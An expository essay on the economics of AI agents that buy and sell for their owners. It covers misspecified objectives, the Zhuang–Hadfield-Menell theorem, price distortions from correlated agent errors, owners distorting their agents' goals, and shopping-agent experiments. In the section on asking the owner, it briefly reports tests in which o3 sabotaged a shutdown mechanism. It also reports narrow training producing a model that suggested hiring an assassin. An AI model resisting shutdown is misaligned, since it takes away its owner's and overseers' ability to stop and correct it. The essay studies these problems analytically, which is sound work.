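Economists have long known that rewarding only what is easy to measure can backfire. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than paying them for test scores, because a bonus would draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a much stronger result about an AI system that optimises without limit.

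In their model, the owner cares about $L$ attributes. She gets amounts $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, where each $s_i$ has a floor $b_i$. Her welfare $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. She cannot have everything because the attributes share a resource limit $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute. The delegate's objective $\tilde U$ includes only $J<L$ of the attributes, and it is continuous and rises with each of those.

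The theorem's main condition is that for every welfare level $u$, the set

$$\{s: C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving in one direction ends up with something either unaffordable or worse than $u$. Then, however low a level $u$ one picks, a delegate that pushes its objective as far as possible will eventually bring welfare down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor under some unnamed attribute is low enough. The result doesn't depend on which attributes the owner named or on how the delegate searches.

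The proof supposes that the delegate stays among the affordable outcomes with welfare of at least $u$. Because that set is closed and bounded, one of its members scores highest on the delegate's objective. If an unnamed attribute of that outcome is still above its floor, the delegate can reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on a named attribute. This raises the score because the unnamed attribute isn't part of the objective. The new outcome scores higher than anything in the set, so it must lie outside, and a delegate that optimises fully must leave the set.

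Diminishing returns are usually enough to satisfy the condition. More precisely, it holds if welfare and resource cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, the welfare gained per unit of resource never rises as an attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero, and no attribute ever becomes almost free. If the owner would swap one attribute for another at a constant rate equal to their relative cost, the condition fails and the delegate's swaps do her no harm.

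### Thirty units of coffee

Suppose that a café owner has 30 to spend on coffee each week. A unit of flavour, freshness or reliable delivery costs 1, every supplier offers at least one unit of each, and the owner's welfare is

$$U=\ln s_1+\ln s_2+\ln s_3.$$

She starts at $(8,8,14)$ and tells her delegate to get more flavour and freshness. She doesn't mention reliability because deliveries have never been a problem. The delegate maximises $\ln s_1+\ln s_2$ and gradually changes suppliers, raising flavour and freshness together.

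| Flavour, freshness, reliability | Delegate's objective | Owner's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8, 14) | 4.16 | 6.80 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| (11.8, 11.8, 6.5) | 4.93 | 6.80 |
| (14.5, 14.5, 1) | 5.35 | 5.35 |

For the first four units, the delegate does what she would have done herself. After about seven and a half units, she is only as well off as when she started, and from then on she is worse off than if she had never delegated. The delegate's score rises throughout, so it gives no indication of when to stop. The delegate ends with the best affordable bundle by its own objective, which is all that the definition of competitive equilibrium requires of a trader.

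The owner's instruction was right when she gave it, because another unit of flavour or freshness was then worth about 1/8 to her and another unit of reliability only 1/14. The delegate made the instruction wrong by carrying it out.

How much she loses depends on the floor, the minimum reliability every supplier must provide. If the floor were eight units, the delegate would stop at $(11,11,8)$, where her welfare is 6.88, still above the start. With a floor of 0.01 her welfare would fall to 0.81, and it would fall without limit as the floor approached zero. Real markets have floors because product-safety law and sellers' own standards rule out the worst goods, and a single purchase offers a limited choice. The theorem's unlimited losses therefore seem a poor description of an ordinary shopping trip. The result also depends on the starting point. An owner who began at $(2,2,26)$ would have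 a welfare of 4.64 and would gain even from a delegate that went all the way to $(14.5,14.5,1)$.

### Errors that the owner did not write

The café owner's mistake was to omit an attribute. A delegate can also have a misspecified objective after an owner has mentioned everything.

Delegates often learn what people want from examples of their choices, which gives noisy estimates. Ford and colleagues found that models gave conflicting valuations for the same owner. Even unbiased errors can lead to bad purchases, because a delegate picks the option that looks best. For example, an owner might value each of 100 hotel rooms at $100 when each costs $110. If the delegate's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $10, the highest estimate will be about $125 on average, and comparing more rooms would raise it further. The delegate books that room for an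 estimated gain of $15, but the owner loses $10.

More data helps, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a very capable system would need an impractical amount. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, including objectives learned from feedback. The information needed for a safe objective is inversely proportional to the chance that a skilled agent could bring about any given outcome. If that chance is one in a million, the designer must in effect supply about a million acceptable outcomes so that one of them is likely to be possible. Their main theorem assumes that judging one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They argue that grouping similar outcomes would barely help, but this assumes that all the outcomes in a group are possible or impossible together. Shopping is easier, because if one pair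 of boots has sold out, a similar pair may be in stock.

A model may also have values from its training that neither the owner nor the developer chose. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security holes. The model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. The experiment shows that narrow training can change behaviour in unrelated areas, though it didn't test purchases. An owner can't correct this by adding attributes to her request, because the behaviour comes from the model's training.

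The remaining source of error is sellers, who, unlike noise, benefit from pushing errors in their own favor. A delegate reads vendors' pages that its owner never sees, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it may act on information she would have rejected. Suppose a roaster's page describes ordinary beans as "rated freshest by experts". The café owner might dismiss the claim, while her delegate might raise its estimate of the beans' freshness. The purchase could then be wrong even if her instruction and the delegate's training were both sound.

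### Asking the owner

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular contact with the owner can prevent the losses in their theorem. At each step she names the attributes where one more unit of resource would help her most, and she stops the delegate when it would help equally for all of them. In the café this would take her to $(10,10,10)$. The guarantee requires that the delegate waste nothing and not move too far between check-ins. She must also be able to stop it, and Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Check-ins also can't correct every purchase, since she can change next week's coffee order but not a non-refundable flight that the delegate has already booked.

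A simpler rule would be for the delegate to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the café, this would prevent any harm but also any gain, because the split of 16 units between flavour and freshness is already the best one. The rule would not work for a first purchase, which has no existing levels to preserve.

Current AI agents are not very good at asking users for missing details. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested phone-operating agents on tasks with missing details, some of which they could infer from the user's history and some of which only the user knew. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the details only the user knew, and between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary.

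Better questions would solve only part of the problem. In the simulated shops that Saracay and colleagues built, an agent could talk to a shopper for five turns and then recommend five items, from which the shopper chose one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received complete preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. In that second condition, none of the five models exceeded 56% in any of the three shops. Their developers have since released stronger models, but the failures came more from how little the shoppers learned than from poor searching. The test also counts only one item as correct, so some of these failures may have been good purchases. *AcCoRD* (2026) likewise includes preferences that users discover only after the agent shows them something relevant, so no direct question could reveal them.

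### When to defer

A delegate that seeks approval for everything saves its owner little work. It should ask only when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the value of the attention the question takes. If a wrong purchase would cost the owner $40 and a question takes $2 worth of her attention, the delegate should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

To apply this rule, the delegate needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Disagreement between models may be a usable warning of error. Arbel and Hoffman report that all six models chose the right answer for 87 of the 119 contracts and all six chose the same wrong answer for two. A delegate that polled the six and asked its owner whenever they disagreed would therefore have interrupted her 30 times and made two mistakes. Nobody seems to have tried this with purchases, where errors may be less visible.

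A designer can also build uncertainty into the objective, so that the delegate treats an instruction as evidence of what the owner wants. Suppose the café's delegate thinks there is a probability $q$ that she cares about reliability as much as the other two attributes. It then maximises

$$\ln s_1+\ln s_2+q\ln s_3,$$

and buys $30q/(2+q)$ units of reliability, or one unit if that is higher. With $q=0.5$ it chooses $(12,12,6)$, where her welfare is 6.76. Even with $q=0.1$ her welfare is 5.68, compared with 5.35 when the delegate is certain that she doesn't care. The uncertain delegate also has a reason to ask her. With $q=0.5$, by its own estimate, an answer would raise her expected welfare from 5.87 to 6.13. But this works only for attributes that the delegate has thought of. If reliability never occurs to it, $q$ is zero.

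Another option is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even very little information about the designer's wishes can support an objective that improves on an uninformed starting point, if the system pursues it weakly enough. The proof shows that a suitable objective and degree of restraint exist, but not how to find them. The café owner would need to know that her delegate should stop after four units, and if she knew that, she could have ordered the coffee herself.

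### What spending limits can do

Owners will probably rely most on spending limits, because limits are easy to state and software can enforce them. *Agent Contracts* (2026) reports full compliance when AI agents passed parts of a fixed budget to one another. Those budgets covered computing resources, so the result is only indirect evidence about purchases. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes a stricter method, in which an agent must formally prove that it is keeping to the agreed terms and a separate program checks the proof.

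Neither would have helped the café owner, whose delegate never spent more than 30. A limit caps the total loss but doesn't improve what the delegate buys. A minimum of eight units of reliability would have protected her, but she would have had to think of reliability to set one.

Limits can even create a conflict of interest between a delegate and its owner. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers an agent that stops when its budget runs out and so ignores losses beyond that point, although its owner has to bear them. Suppose a delegate has $100 left and can make a deal that is equally likely to gain $150 or lose $200. The delegate counts the loss as only $100, so it values the deal at $25 on average. The owner would have to pay the whole $200, so the deal is worth minus $25 to her. She could prevent this by capping what the delegate can commit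 her to, as well as what it can spend.

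## What misspecified buyers do to prices and efficiency

The café owner's delegate made purchases too small to affect any price, so she alone bore the loss from its mistake. In a small market, or when many delegates make the same mistake, the mistake also changes prices. Other people may then lose more than the owner does, and the owner may even gain.

### One wrong weight

In the two-trader economy, A starts with ten units of good 1 and B with ten units of good 2, and with faithful delegates each ends with five units of both. Suppose A's delegate instead has the objective

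$$x_1^{0.8}\,x_2^{0.2}.$$

A trader with this objective spends 80% of its budget on good 1 at any price, instead of half. A's whole budget comes from ten units of good 1, so the delegate keeps eight of them. B's delegate is still faithful and buys $5/p$ units. The market for good 1 clears when

$$8+\frac5p=10,$$

which gives $p=2.5$ instead of 1. A ends with eight units of good 1 and five of good 2, written (8, 5), and B ends with (2, 5).

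This outcome is efficient by the delegates' objectives. Each delegate would give up 2.5 units of good 2 for one more unit of good 1, so they have no reason to trade further. But A, the owner, would give up only 5/8 of a unit. If A gave B two units of good 1 for two units of good 2, A would have (6, 7) and B would have (4, 3). A's utility would rise from 6.32 to 6.48 and B's from 3.16 to 3.46. A's delegate would refuse this trade because its score would drop from 7.3 to 6.2.

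The first theorem's proof fails at step 2, the claim that any bundle better than the chosen one must cost more than the trader's budget. At the equilibrium prices, the better bundle (6, 7) costs 22 and A has 25 to spend, so A's delegate could have bought it.

Even so, A is better off than with a faithful delegate, which would have given A a utility of 5. If the price had stayed at 1, the misspecified delegate would have bought (8, 2), and A's utility would have fallen to 4. This worse bundle at given prices is the first of the two distortions that Hadfield and Koh describe. The second is the change in price. By holding back good 1, the delegate makes it scarce, so A gets five units of good 2 for only two units of good 1, which leaves B worse off.

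With a weight of 0.9, the price would be 5 and A would sell one unit. A monopolist who refused to sell below 5 would get the same result. But the delegate takes the price as given and never bluffs, so a regulator who checked only for price-taking would find nothing wrong.

### Errors in a large market

Now let there be a thousand owners of each type, and let $w$ be the average weight that the A-type delegates put on good 1. If the B-type delegates are faithful, the market clears when $10w+5/p=10$, so

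$$p=\frac{0.5}{1-w}.$$

| Delegates' weights on good 1 | Price of good 1 | Utility of A-type owners | Utility of B-type owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A-types half 0.3 and half 0.7, B-types 0.5 | 1 | 4.58 | 5 |
| A-types 0.6, B-types 0.5 | 1.25 | 5.48 | 4.47 |
| All 0.6 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |

In the second row, the errors average out to zero and the price stays at 1. Each A-type owner still loses 8.3% of her utility because her delegate is off by 0.2. An owner with (7, 3) and an owner with (3, 7) could swap two units of good 1 for two units of good 2 and both have (5, 5), but their delegates would reject the swap. The outcome is therefore inefficient even though the price is right.

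In the third row, all the A-type delegates share a smaller error. Their owners gain 9.5% and the B-type owners lose 10.6%, as if the A-type delegates had formed a cartel, though nobody organised one. As in a cartel, each member would do better by leaving. An A-type owner who corrected her own delegate would get (5, 6.25), which raises her utility from 5.48 to 5.59. If all the A-type owners did this, their utility would return to 5. Each owner has little reason to make the correction, however, because an error of 0.1 lowers her utility by only 2% at the going price. An owner's loss grows roughly with the square of her delegate's error, whereas the transfer between the two groups grows in proportion to the shared error.

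In the last row, every delegate overvalues good 1 by the same amount, as might happen if both sides of the market used one model. The price of good 1 is 50% too high. Yet each A-type owner holds six units of each good and each B-type owner holds four of each, so no trade could make both owners better off. Because the owners have the same tastes and their delegates all misjudge those tastes in the same way, the mistake only moves wealth from the owners of good 2 to the owners of good 1. It would do more harm if the owners' tastes differed, or if firms responded to the high price by producing more of good 1.

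### Many delegates on one model

Real errors will be neither fully independent nor identical. Suppose that each of $n$ delegates has an error with standard deviation $s$, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is then

$$s^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n}+\rho\right).$$

As the market grows, the first term goes to zero but the second remains, so the average is never more reliable than an average over $1/\rho$ independent delegates, however large $n$ is.

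Researchers have estimated $\rho$ for forecasts but not for purchases. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the formula a million would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. A market of ten agents answered 67.6% of its questions correctly, no better than a single agent, which answered 70.2% correctly.

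Suppose the errors in the thousand A-type delegates' weights had the same correlation and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average weight would typically be off by about 0.08, and the price would commonly fall between 0.86 and 1.20. If the errors were independent, the price would typically stay within 1% of its proper value.

Using delegates from different companies might help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as explanations. But these figures probably overstate the problem for purchases. Two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors because the same events surprise both, whereas no such shared surprises affect delegates' estimates of their owners'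 tastes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models will also agree more often than independent chance predicts if they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if none depends on another. This matters for deciding whether to blame the models' common origins, but less for a market, where the price responds to a shared error whatever its cause.

Some biases do vary between models. The models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment differed widely in risk aversion, so a market with several models would at least average over their default attitudes to risk. But owners may not create that variety on their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluations would.

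### When do errors leave prices alone?

Hadfield and Koh's two conditions for undistorted prices are that markets are large and that delegates' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

The first condition is needed even when errors average zero. If there is only one A, whose delegate is equally likely to have a weight of 0.3 or 0.7, the price is either 0.71 or 1.67, so the average price is 1.19 rather than 1. The A-type cartel shows why the second condition is also needed.

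Together the conditions worked in the thousand-owner economy only because a delegate's demand for good 1, $10w$, is linear in the weight. Suppose the delegates instead estimate how many times as much their owner cares about good 1 as about good 2. The right answer is 1. Half of the A-type delegates estimate 0.2 and the other half 1.8, so the errors again average zero. A delegate with the estimate $r$ spends $r/(1+r)$ of its budget on good 1, which is 16.7% for the first half and 64.3% for the second. The average is 40.5%, and the price falls to 0.84.

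The owners' tastes are the same as before, and only their delegates' representation of them has changed. "Zero-mean" therefore has to describe errors in the quantities delegates demand at the going price, not errors in their objectives. The difference can be large for goods that come in whole units. Suppose a thousand owners each value a room at $100 and the price is $110. None of them should book, but if their delegates' estimates of that value are normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10, about 160 delegates will.

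### Perrier's first theorem

Before he turned to the second welfare theorem, Perrier restated the first one in April 2026 for an economy that contains delegates. A delegate in his model has an objective $U$ but no welfare of its own, and its owner has a welfare function $W$. He calls the gap $D=U-W$ the divergence. For A's delegate with a weight of 0.8, after taking logarithms of both functions,

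$$D=(0.8\ln x_1+0.2\ln x_2)-(0.5\ln x_1+0.5\ln x_2)=0.3\ln\frac{x_1}{x_2}.$$

The delegate overrates good 1, so the divergence $D$ is positive for bundles with more of it. As Perrier notes, the size of $D$ is meaningful only if $U$ and $W$ are on a common scale, since rescaling either changes $D$ without changing any choice.

The theorem lists seven conditions under which a competitive equilibrium is efficient for those whose welfare counts. Several extend familiar assumptions such as price-taking. Others require that sellers disclose quality and liability, and that nobody manipulates another's beliefs without compensation or regulation. The condition on delegates is that the divergence must either be zero or be "internalised". Internalising it takes a charge $c$, which the owner pays as part of her budget, such that

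$$\arg\max\,(U-c)\subseteq\arg\max W$$

over the bundles she can afford. In words, once the delegate has to reckon with the charge, anything it picks is something its owner would have picked. Step 2 of the proof then holds again, and the rest is the classical argument.

This condition assumes most of what one would like to prove. For A's delegate, a charge equal to $D$ would work, because $U-D=W$. But whoever sets that charge has to know that A's true weight is 0.5, and anyone who knows that could write it into the objective instead. Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of how developers trained the delegate. These might well shrink the divergence, but a delegate that buys a bundle even slightly different from the owner's best still violates the theorem's condition. The charge is also defined on the scale of utility, while the owner pays it from a budget of goods, and the definition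 gives no rate for converting one into the other.

Perrier does not claim the converse. If a divergence remains, the theorem does not guarantee efficiency, but the outcome can still be efficient, as it is in the economy where every delegate has a weight of 0.6 and none meets the condition.

He also derives a limit on the owner's loss at given prices. Let $z^\dagger$ be the bundle the delegate buys and $z^\#$ the best one for the owner. The delegate scores its own choice at least as high, so $W(z^\dagger)+D(z^\dagger)\ge W(z^\#)+D(z^\#)$, and therefore

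$$W(z^\#)-W(z^\dagger)\le D(z^\dagger)-D(z^\#).$$

At a price of 2.5, A's delegate buys (8, 5), although (5, 12.5) would have been best for A. The formula puts an upper bound of 34% on A's loss of utility, and the actual loss is 20%. But this comparison holds the price fixed. A is still better off than with a faithful delegate, which would have brought the price back down to 1. The formula also doesn't capture the loss to B, who loses the most despite having a faithful delegate.

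### Owners who choose a false objective

If A gains from a delegate with the wrong weight, A has a reason to set the wrong weight on purpose. So does B.

| A's delegate: weight on good 1 | B's delegate: weight on good 2 | Price of good 1 | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

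A does better with a higher weight whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the incentive to raise the weights continues past 0.8. As both weights approach 1, the owners stop trading and their utilities fall to zero. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar contest in which people choose their agents' preferences before the agents bargain, and they warn of a "race to the bottom". An employer can hardly change how much a human negotiator cares about reaching a deal, but she could specify it for an AI agent. The loss doesn't show up in the price, which is 1 in both the first and last rows.

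Competition weakens the temptation. With $n$ owners on each side, one owner's weight moves the average by only $1/n$ as much. An A-type owner who sets her delegate's weight at $w$, when the average for her side is $\bar w$, gets a utility proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{1-\bar w}}.$$

If everyone on her side chooses the best weight given what the others do, they all settle on $n/(2n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of owners on each side. That is 0.67 with two owners, 0.53 with ten and 0.5003 with a thousand. When both sides do this, utility is 4.71 with two owners on each side and 4.99 with ten.

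Here $n$ is the number of parties that choose weights, not the number of owners. If one company supplied the delegates of all thousand sellers and set their weights together, $n$ would be 1 again. Hadfield and Koh mention that a company could arrange collusion this way, by selling agents that are good at keeping prices up.

### Managers and learning programs

The idea is older than AI agents. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) asked what a firm's owner should pay a manager to do when a rival firm also has a manager. The owner cares only about profit but can reward the manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue, with weight $\alpha$ on profit and $1-\alpha$ on sales. Such a manager acts as if each unit cost only $\alpha$ times its real cost, and so produces more. The rival's manager knows this and produces less, which benefits the first owner, but the rival's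 owner can use the same incentive.

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) replace the managers with learning programs. Each firm tells its program what a unit costs to make, and the programs then repeatedly choose how much to produce. Each program minimises regret, so in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed output would have done against its rival's actual choices. In their example, the market price is 1 minus total output, and the true unit cost is 1/2.

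| Cost that firm 1 and firm 2 report | Outputs | Price | Real profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.667 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.625 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.600 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost gains if the other firm reports honestly. In equilibrium both report a cost of 2/5, and each earns 28% less than if both had been honest, while their customers pay a lower price. For the same market, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives $\alpha=0.8$. The managers in their model would therefore treat the cost as $0.8\times\tfrac12=\tfrac25$, so outputs, price and profits would be the same as with the learning programs.

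The programs reach this result by responding only to past play, without threatening or reasoning about each other. Fershtman and Judd's managers have to know how their rivals are paid, or learn it over time. In the exchange economy, B's delegate needs only the price.

Kolumbus and Nisan show that honesty is an equilibrium in such markets only when neither firm has any production costs, or when at least one firm would produce nothing anyway. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes profit by understating them far enough to drive the rival out. In another game they examine, both users end up better off when they both lie than when they are both honest. In games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, the users' lies leave both with the same payoffs as telling the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan also report that these programs reverse the usual advice about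 auctions. Users gain by misinforming their programs in a second-price auction, where people should normally bid their true values, but do best to be truthful in a first-price auction.

The direction in which owners distort their managers' objectives depends on how firms compete. When firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners penalise sales, so each manager charges more and the rival follows. Both firms then earn more at their customers' expense. Sklivas (1987) independently found the same pair of results. An owner of pricing software would therefore want to program it to give sales less weight than she does. As in the exchange economy, the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows, which Fershtman and Judd prove for firms that choose outputs.

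Fershtman and Judd point to one defence, which is for the owner to order a fixed output so that the rival has nothing to influence. But she then gives up the manager's ability to respond to changes in demand or cost, which is much of the reason to delegate.

All this makes misspecified objectives harder to diagnose. An auditor who finds that a firm's delegate undervalues costs can't conclude that somebody made a mistake, and an economist can't infer the firm's costs from what its delegate does.

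### Distortions that lower prices

Wrong objectives can also help buyers. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) study a monopolist whose customers each want one unit, with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. If production costs nothing, the monopolist's best price is 0.5. Half the customers buy, the seller earns 0.25, and the buyers' total gain (valuation minus price) is 0.125.

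Suppose someone can raise individual customers' willingness to pay by persuasion, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. If the aim is to help customers as a group, the best plan lowers the price to about 0.27. It does this by raising the willingness to pay of customers who value the good at between about 0.07 and 0.27 to exactly 0.27. The seller will then cut the price if about 93% of customers buy, because $0.27\times0.93\approx0.25$. Measured by their original valuations and excluding the cost of persuasion, customers' total gain roughly doubles to 0.247. Those who always wanted the good pay much less for it, but those who were persuaded lose because they pay more than the good is worth to them.

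When the seller uses the same technique, the price rises instead, to about 0.82, and persuasion keeps the customers whom that price would otherwise drive away. If the seller had to raise everyone's valuation by the same amount, the price would rise only to 0.57. Targeting individuals therefore makes persuasion more powerful in either direction.

Dai and Koh's model is about advertising, but Hadfield and Koh apply it to delegates whose choices differ from their owners' preferences. The arithmetic is the same, so if delegates bought at 0.27 for owners who value the good at 0.1, a monopolist would lower its price just as it would for persuaded customers. However, one defence of advertising does not apply to delegates. An advertiser might say that its customers have come to value the product more, a case Dai and Koh also work out, but an owner whose delegate overpays values the good no more than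 she did before.

Owners who lose from having a misspecified delegate would each prefer a faithful one, and in a large market any one of them could switch without affecting the price. Only a company that set the defaults for many delegates could keep the misspecified ones in use, and it would have to decide which customers should lose for the benefit of the others.

### Inaccurate representatives

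In some markets, people look for a partner, an employee or a therapist, and there is no price to average out their mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models a person who can either meet a few candidates herself or let an "AI clone", a program trained to imitate her, compare itself with the clones of any number of candidates. Each person is a point in a $k$-dimensional space, with one dimension per attribute, and people who are closer together match better. Each clone has a random error in every attribute. These errors are independent and average zero, as Hadfield and Koh's second condition requires.

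The clones' advantage is limited. Even among infinitely many candidates, the one whose clone matches hers perfectly is still some distance from her, because the two clones' errors may have cancelled out a real difference. The best of $m$ people she meets gets arbitrarily close to her as $m$ grows. With one attribute and an error of 0.05, on a scale where people range from −1 to 1, meeting 17 people beats any number of clones. Meeting two people is sufficient when there are enough attributes, which was about 150 in a simulation with 10,000 clones.

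That last result is less dramatic than it sounds, because with 150 attributes nearly everyone is almost equally far away. By Liang's formulas, a random stranger is at an average distance of 0.993 and the closer of two strangers at 0.990, so meeting a second person hardly helps either. Adding attributes also makes the clones' task harder, because people differ less in each attribute while the error in each stays the same size, about 0.22 in the simulation. With 150 attributes, people typically differ from the average by only about 0.08 in any single attribute, so the errors are nearly three times as large as the differences the clones are supposed to detect. If the errors shrank in step with those differences, the comparison could change considerably. Liang shows that, for a fixed number of attributes, the platform's best match becomes perfect as the errors shrink to zero.

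The model also applies to some purchases. Liang gives the example of a family that can either visit a few houses or describe its ideal home to an AI system that searches thousands. The family could also visit only houses shortlisted by the system, but Liang conjectures that this would be little better than visiting houses at random when homes have very many attributes.

In her other main result, half of the candidates have shared more personal data, so their clones are more accurate, and the two halves are otherwise alike. The platform picks someone from the data-rich half more than half of the time, and almost always when there are many attributes and many candidates. If people let delegates choose for them, people the algorithms have less data on may therefore lose out, even though nobody's tastes are biased against them and every error averages zero.

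## Experiments in which AI agents buy and sell for others

Delegates can misjudge their owners, but they also work quickly and cheaply. An owner may benefit from a delegate that chooses slightly worse than she would if it saves her an afternoon of searching or finds an offer she would have missed. Shahidi and colleagues are hopeful about AI agents because they could lower transaction costs, the costs of using a market: learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. Most of these costs are for human time, and an agent might do the same work for almost nothing, which would bring real markets closer to the conditions textbooks assume.

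An AI agent could compare every phone contract with its owner's actual usage, and phone companies would earn less from customers who pick the wrong plan. It could also bargain with many landlords at once and start months early, because it loses little by waiting. Shahidi and colleagues also think that agents could make better market rules practical, such as deferred acceptance, a 1962 procedure for matching two sides of a market, such as workers and employers. It ensures that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. But everyone has to rank all their options first, which few people have the patience to do.

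Shahidi and colleagues have reservations too. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers may get so many applications that they can't find the best candidate. Sellers may respond to better search by making their prices harder to compare. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, presumably because a buyer who has found exactly what she wants is less willing to switch. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the arrival of the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. A shopping platform's agent may also steer its user towards whatever benefits the platform. Shahidi and colleagues therefore think experiments are needed to determine the net effect on welfare.

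### What shopping agents respond to

One of their predictions is that rational agents will be hard to influence with nudges and uninformative advertising. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) supports only part of this prediction. The researchers used Amazon listings to build a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and had three models each choose one product to buy, with no real payment or delivery. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page by shuffling the positions and randomly varying prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels.

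They used the choices to estimate the effect of each feature separately. The table shows what their estimates imply for eight identical products. Position shouldn't matter in that case, so each place on the page should get 12.5% of sales.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, from left to right | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% |
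| Bottom row, from left to right | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

A seller that moved from the bottom row of the page to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales when the buying agent was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could charge only about 17% more when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The page layout gives the seller market power, and the agent's owner pays the higher price.

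The agents were slightly less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored", whose share fell from 10% to between 8% and 9%. But the shop's own "Overall Pick" label raised a product's share to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. The researchers assigned this label at random, so it carried no information about the product. In a real shop it might, so trusting it isn't necessarily foolish, but a platform could use it to steer other people's agents as well as its own.

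Some tests had a single right answer. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product was instead rated 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials. Newer models made fewer such mistakes, and all the models did better when the differences were larger.

Telling the agents to ignore a product's position barely changed its effect. When the instructions also told them to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but position still mattered. The bias persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so it didn't come from looking at a web page.

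When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of products to favouring the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products. To sellers, this would look like a change in taste, although the owners' preferences had not changed. Errors that many delegates share don't average out, as the thousand-owner economy showed, and an update can change them all at once. In a revised version of the paper, Allouah and colleagues again find that agents often concentrate on a few products and ignore others, and that these preferences are unstable.

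Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping agent. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a quarter had large effects, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover. Only one seller at a time had a rewritten description, so the gains might shrink if every seller had one.

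These results don't measure how much an owner would lose, because the agent had no owner. Its instructions were to choose something suitable for a typical person, on behalf of a shopper with no particular requirements. When staplers are equally good, position bias would harm the sellers more than the owner. The text-list results suggest that position will also matter in shops that deal with agents directly, but the favoured positions will probably change with each model.

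### Delegates with a shopping list

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft researchers built with invented people, businesses and money. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents deal with 300 businesses' agents. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one set of runs and building contractors in another. To measure welfare, the researchers gave each customer a list of wants, made up of one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays.

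A purchase satisfies the owner only if it includes everything she asked for. Her gain is

$$U=V\cdot F-P,$$

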